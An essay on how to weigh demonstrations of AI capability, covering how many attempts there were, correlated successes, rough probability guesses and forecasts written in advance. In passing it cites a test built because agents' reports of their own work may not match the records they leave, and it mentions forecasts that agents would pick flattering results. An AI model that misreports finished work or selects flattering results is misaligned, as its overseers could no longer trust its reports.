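Knowing how many attempts failed would solve most of the problem of weighing a demonstration, since one success in 30 attempts practically rules out a reliable agent. Kirgis and colleagues raise this point about research papers written by AI. Generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many to conferences and announce only the ones that get in. Conference reviewing also involves a lot of luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. In 2025, the company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Three papers is a small sample, but readers can learn more from one success in three than from one success in an unknown number of attempts.

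The same formula applies to embarrassing failures. A chatbot that answers a kind of question correctly 95 per cent of the time has a 79 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 30 attempts. Millions of people use chatbots, and any of them can post a screenshot of the silliest answer they get. A screenshot of one mistake is therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot is usually wrong.

A benchmark is usually a better guide to average performance than either the best or the worst clip. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports on a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, in which agents completed about one in four tasks taken from the work of real professionals. Someone with all the results could easily make an impressive video from the successes or a funny one from the failures.

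### Several demonstrations of one model

Companies often launch a model with several demonstrations. If a new model builds an app, a website and a small game, and each success alone would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiplying the three ratios would raise an observer's probability from 30 to 59 per cent.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the results are independent within each hypothesis, meaning that one success doesn't make the next more likely. Three successes by the same model are very unlikely to be independent, because they depend on the same training and probably the same harness, and the same people chose the tasks. Once the model has built the app, few people would be surprised if it built the website. If each later success has a probability of 0.95 when the hypothesis is true and 0.9 when it is false, its ratio is only about 1.06. The two later successes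 then raise the observer's estimate only from 39 per cent to 42 per cent.

Repeated failures by one model are not fully independent evidence. In the research test, both rejected papers came from Opus 4.8 in the same harness, so the second rejection added less than the first. The run with GPT-5.6 Sol was more useful because another company had built both the model and the harness, although the question and the people running the test were the same. Results from other researchers on a different kind of task are more useful still. Kirgis and colleagues cite models' failure to improve with practice at Epoch AI's board game, which looks like a similar weakness.

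News coverage can make one piece of evidence feel like many. Ten articles about the same cave, or the same two papers, should shift an observer's view no more than one good article would.

### The objection that the probabilities are guesses

The 0.6 and the 0.8 in the Mt. Moon example are guesses, and a critic can fairly object that the calculation turns them into a figure that looks scientific. The critic is right about the precision, because the difference between 30 and 33 per cent means almost nothing when the inputs are this rough.

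But anyone who changes their mind after a demonstration is already making these guesses. Writing them down lets other people see them and object to specific ones. An observer can also try a range of guesses and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose the probability of getting stuck is between 0.5 and 0.75 if the hypothesis is true, and between 0.8 and 0.9 if it is false. The estimate after Mt. Moon would then be between 19 and 29 per cent. With any of these guesses, falling to 5 per cent would be an overreaction and not moving at all would be a slight underreaction.

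A more serious problem is that people can choose their guesses after seeing the result. After watching Claude win, an optimist can easily decide that a win would have been very surprising if progress were slow, and a sceptic can just as easily decide that it was going to happen anyway. Since Bayes' rule can't prevent this, observers can guard against it by writing down their guesses before the demonstration.

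### Questions to ask, and a forecast to write first

An observer can get most of the benefit of these calculations by asking a few questions about any demonstration:

- What exactly did the system do, and what larger claim do people want it to support?
- How many attempts were there, and who chose the one on show?
- What did people and the harness contribute?
- Could the system have found the answer online or in its training data?
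- Who decided that it had succeeded, and how did they check?
- How often does it succeed when somebody repeats the task, and at what cost?
- How likely was this result if the larger claim is false?

People skip the last question most often, and the answers to the others help with it. Many attempts, a lot of help, or an answer in the training data makes a success more likely even if the larger claim is false.

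Some newer tests address the questions about checking and repetition. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes one from Microsoft that checks the records an agent leaves behind rather than the agent's own report of its work. It also measures whether the agent can succeed twenty times in a row. That is a demanding standard, since an agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would have only a 12 per cent chance of meeting it.

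The observer should write down a forecast before looking at the result. Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to do this before the research test. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections should not have surprised most of them much. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agent to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would have avoided.

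The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely problems expected the agent to get caught in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, but the agents resolved all but one of the technical obstacles they met. Seven expected it to select flattering results, but the team found that the agents abandoned their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Without written forecasts, the collaborators could easily have misremembered these results as what they had expected.

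A good forecast includes an event, a date, a probability, and what the observer will believe after each outcome. For example, someone who puts the week-long-tasks hypothesis at 33 per cent might decide to move to 45 if an agent finishes *Pokémon Brown*, a little-known fan-made game, without human help by June 2027, and to 28 if none does. The average of 45 and 28, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal 33, so the observer must think there is about a 30 per cent chance that an agent will finish the game. An observer who thinks the chance is 80 per cent should change at least one of those numbers before the run begins.
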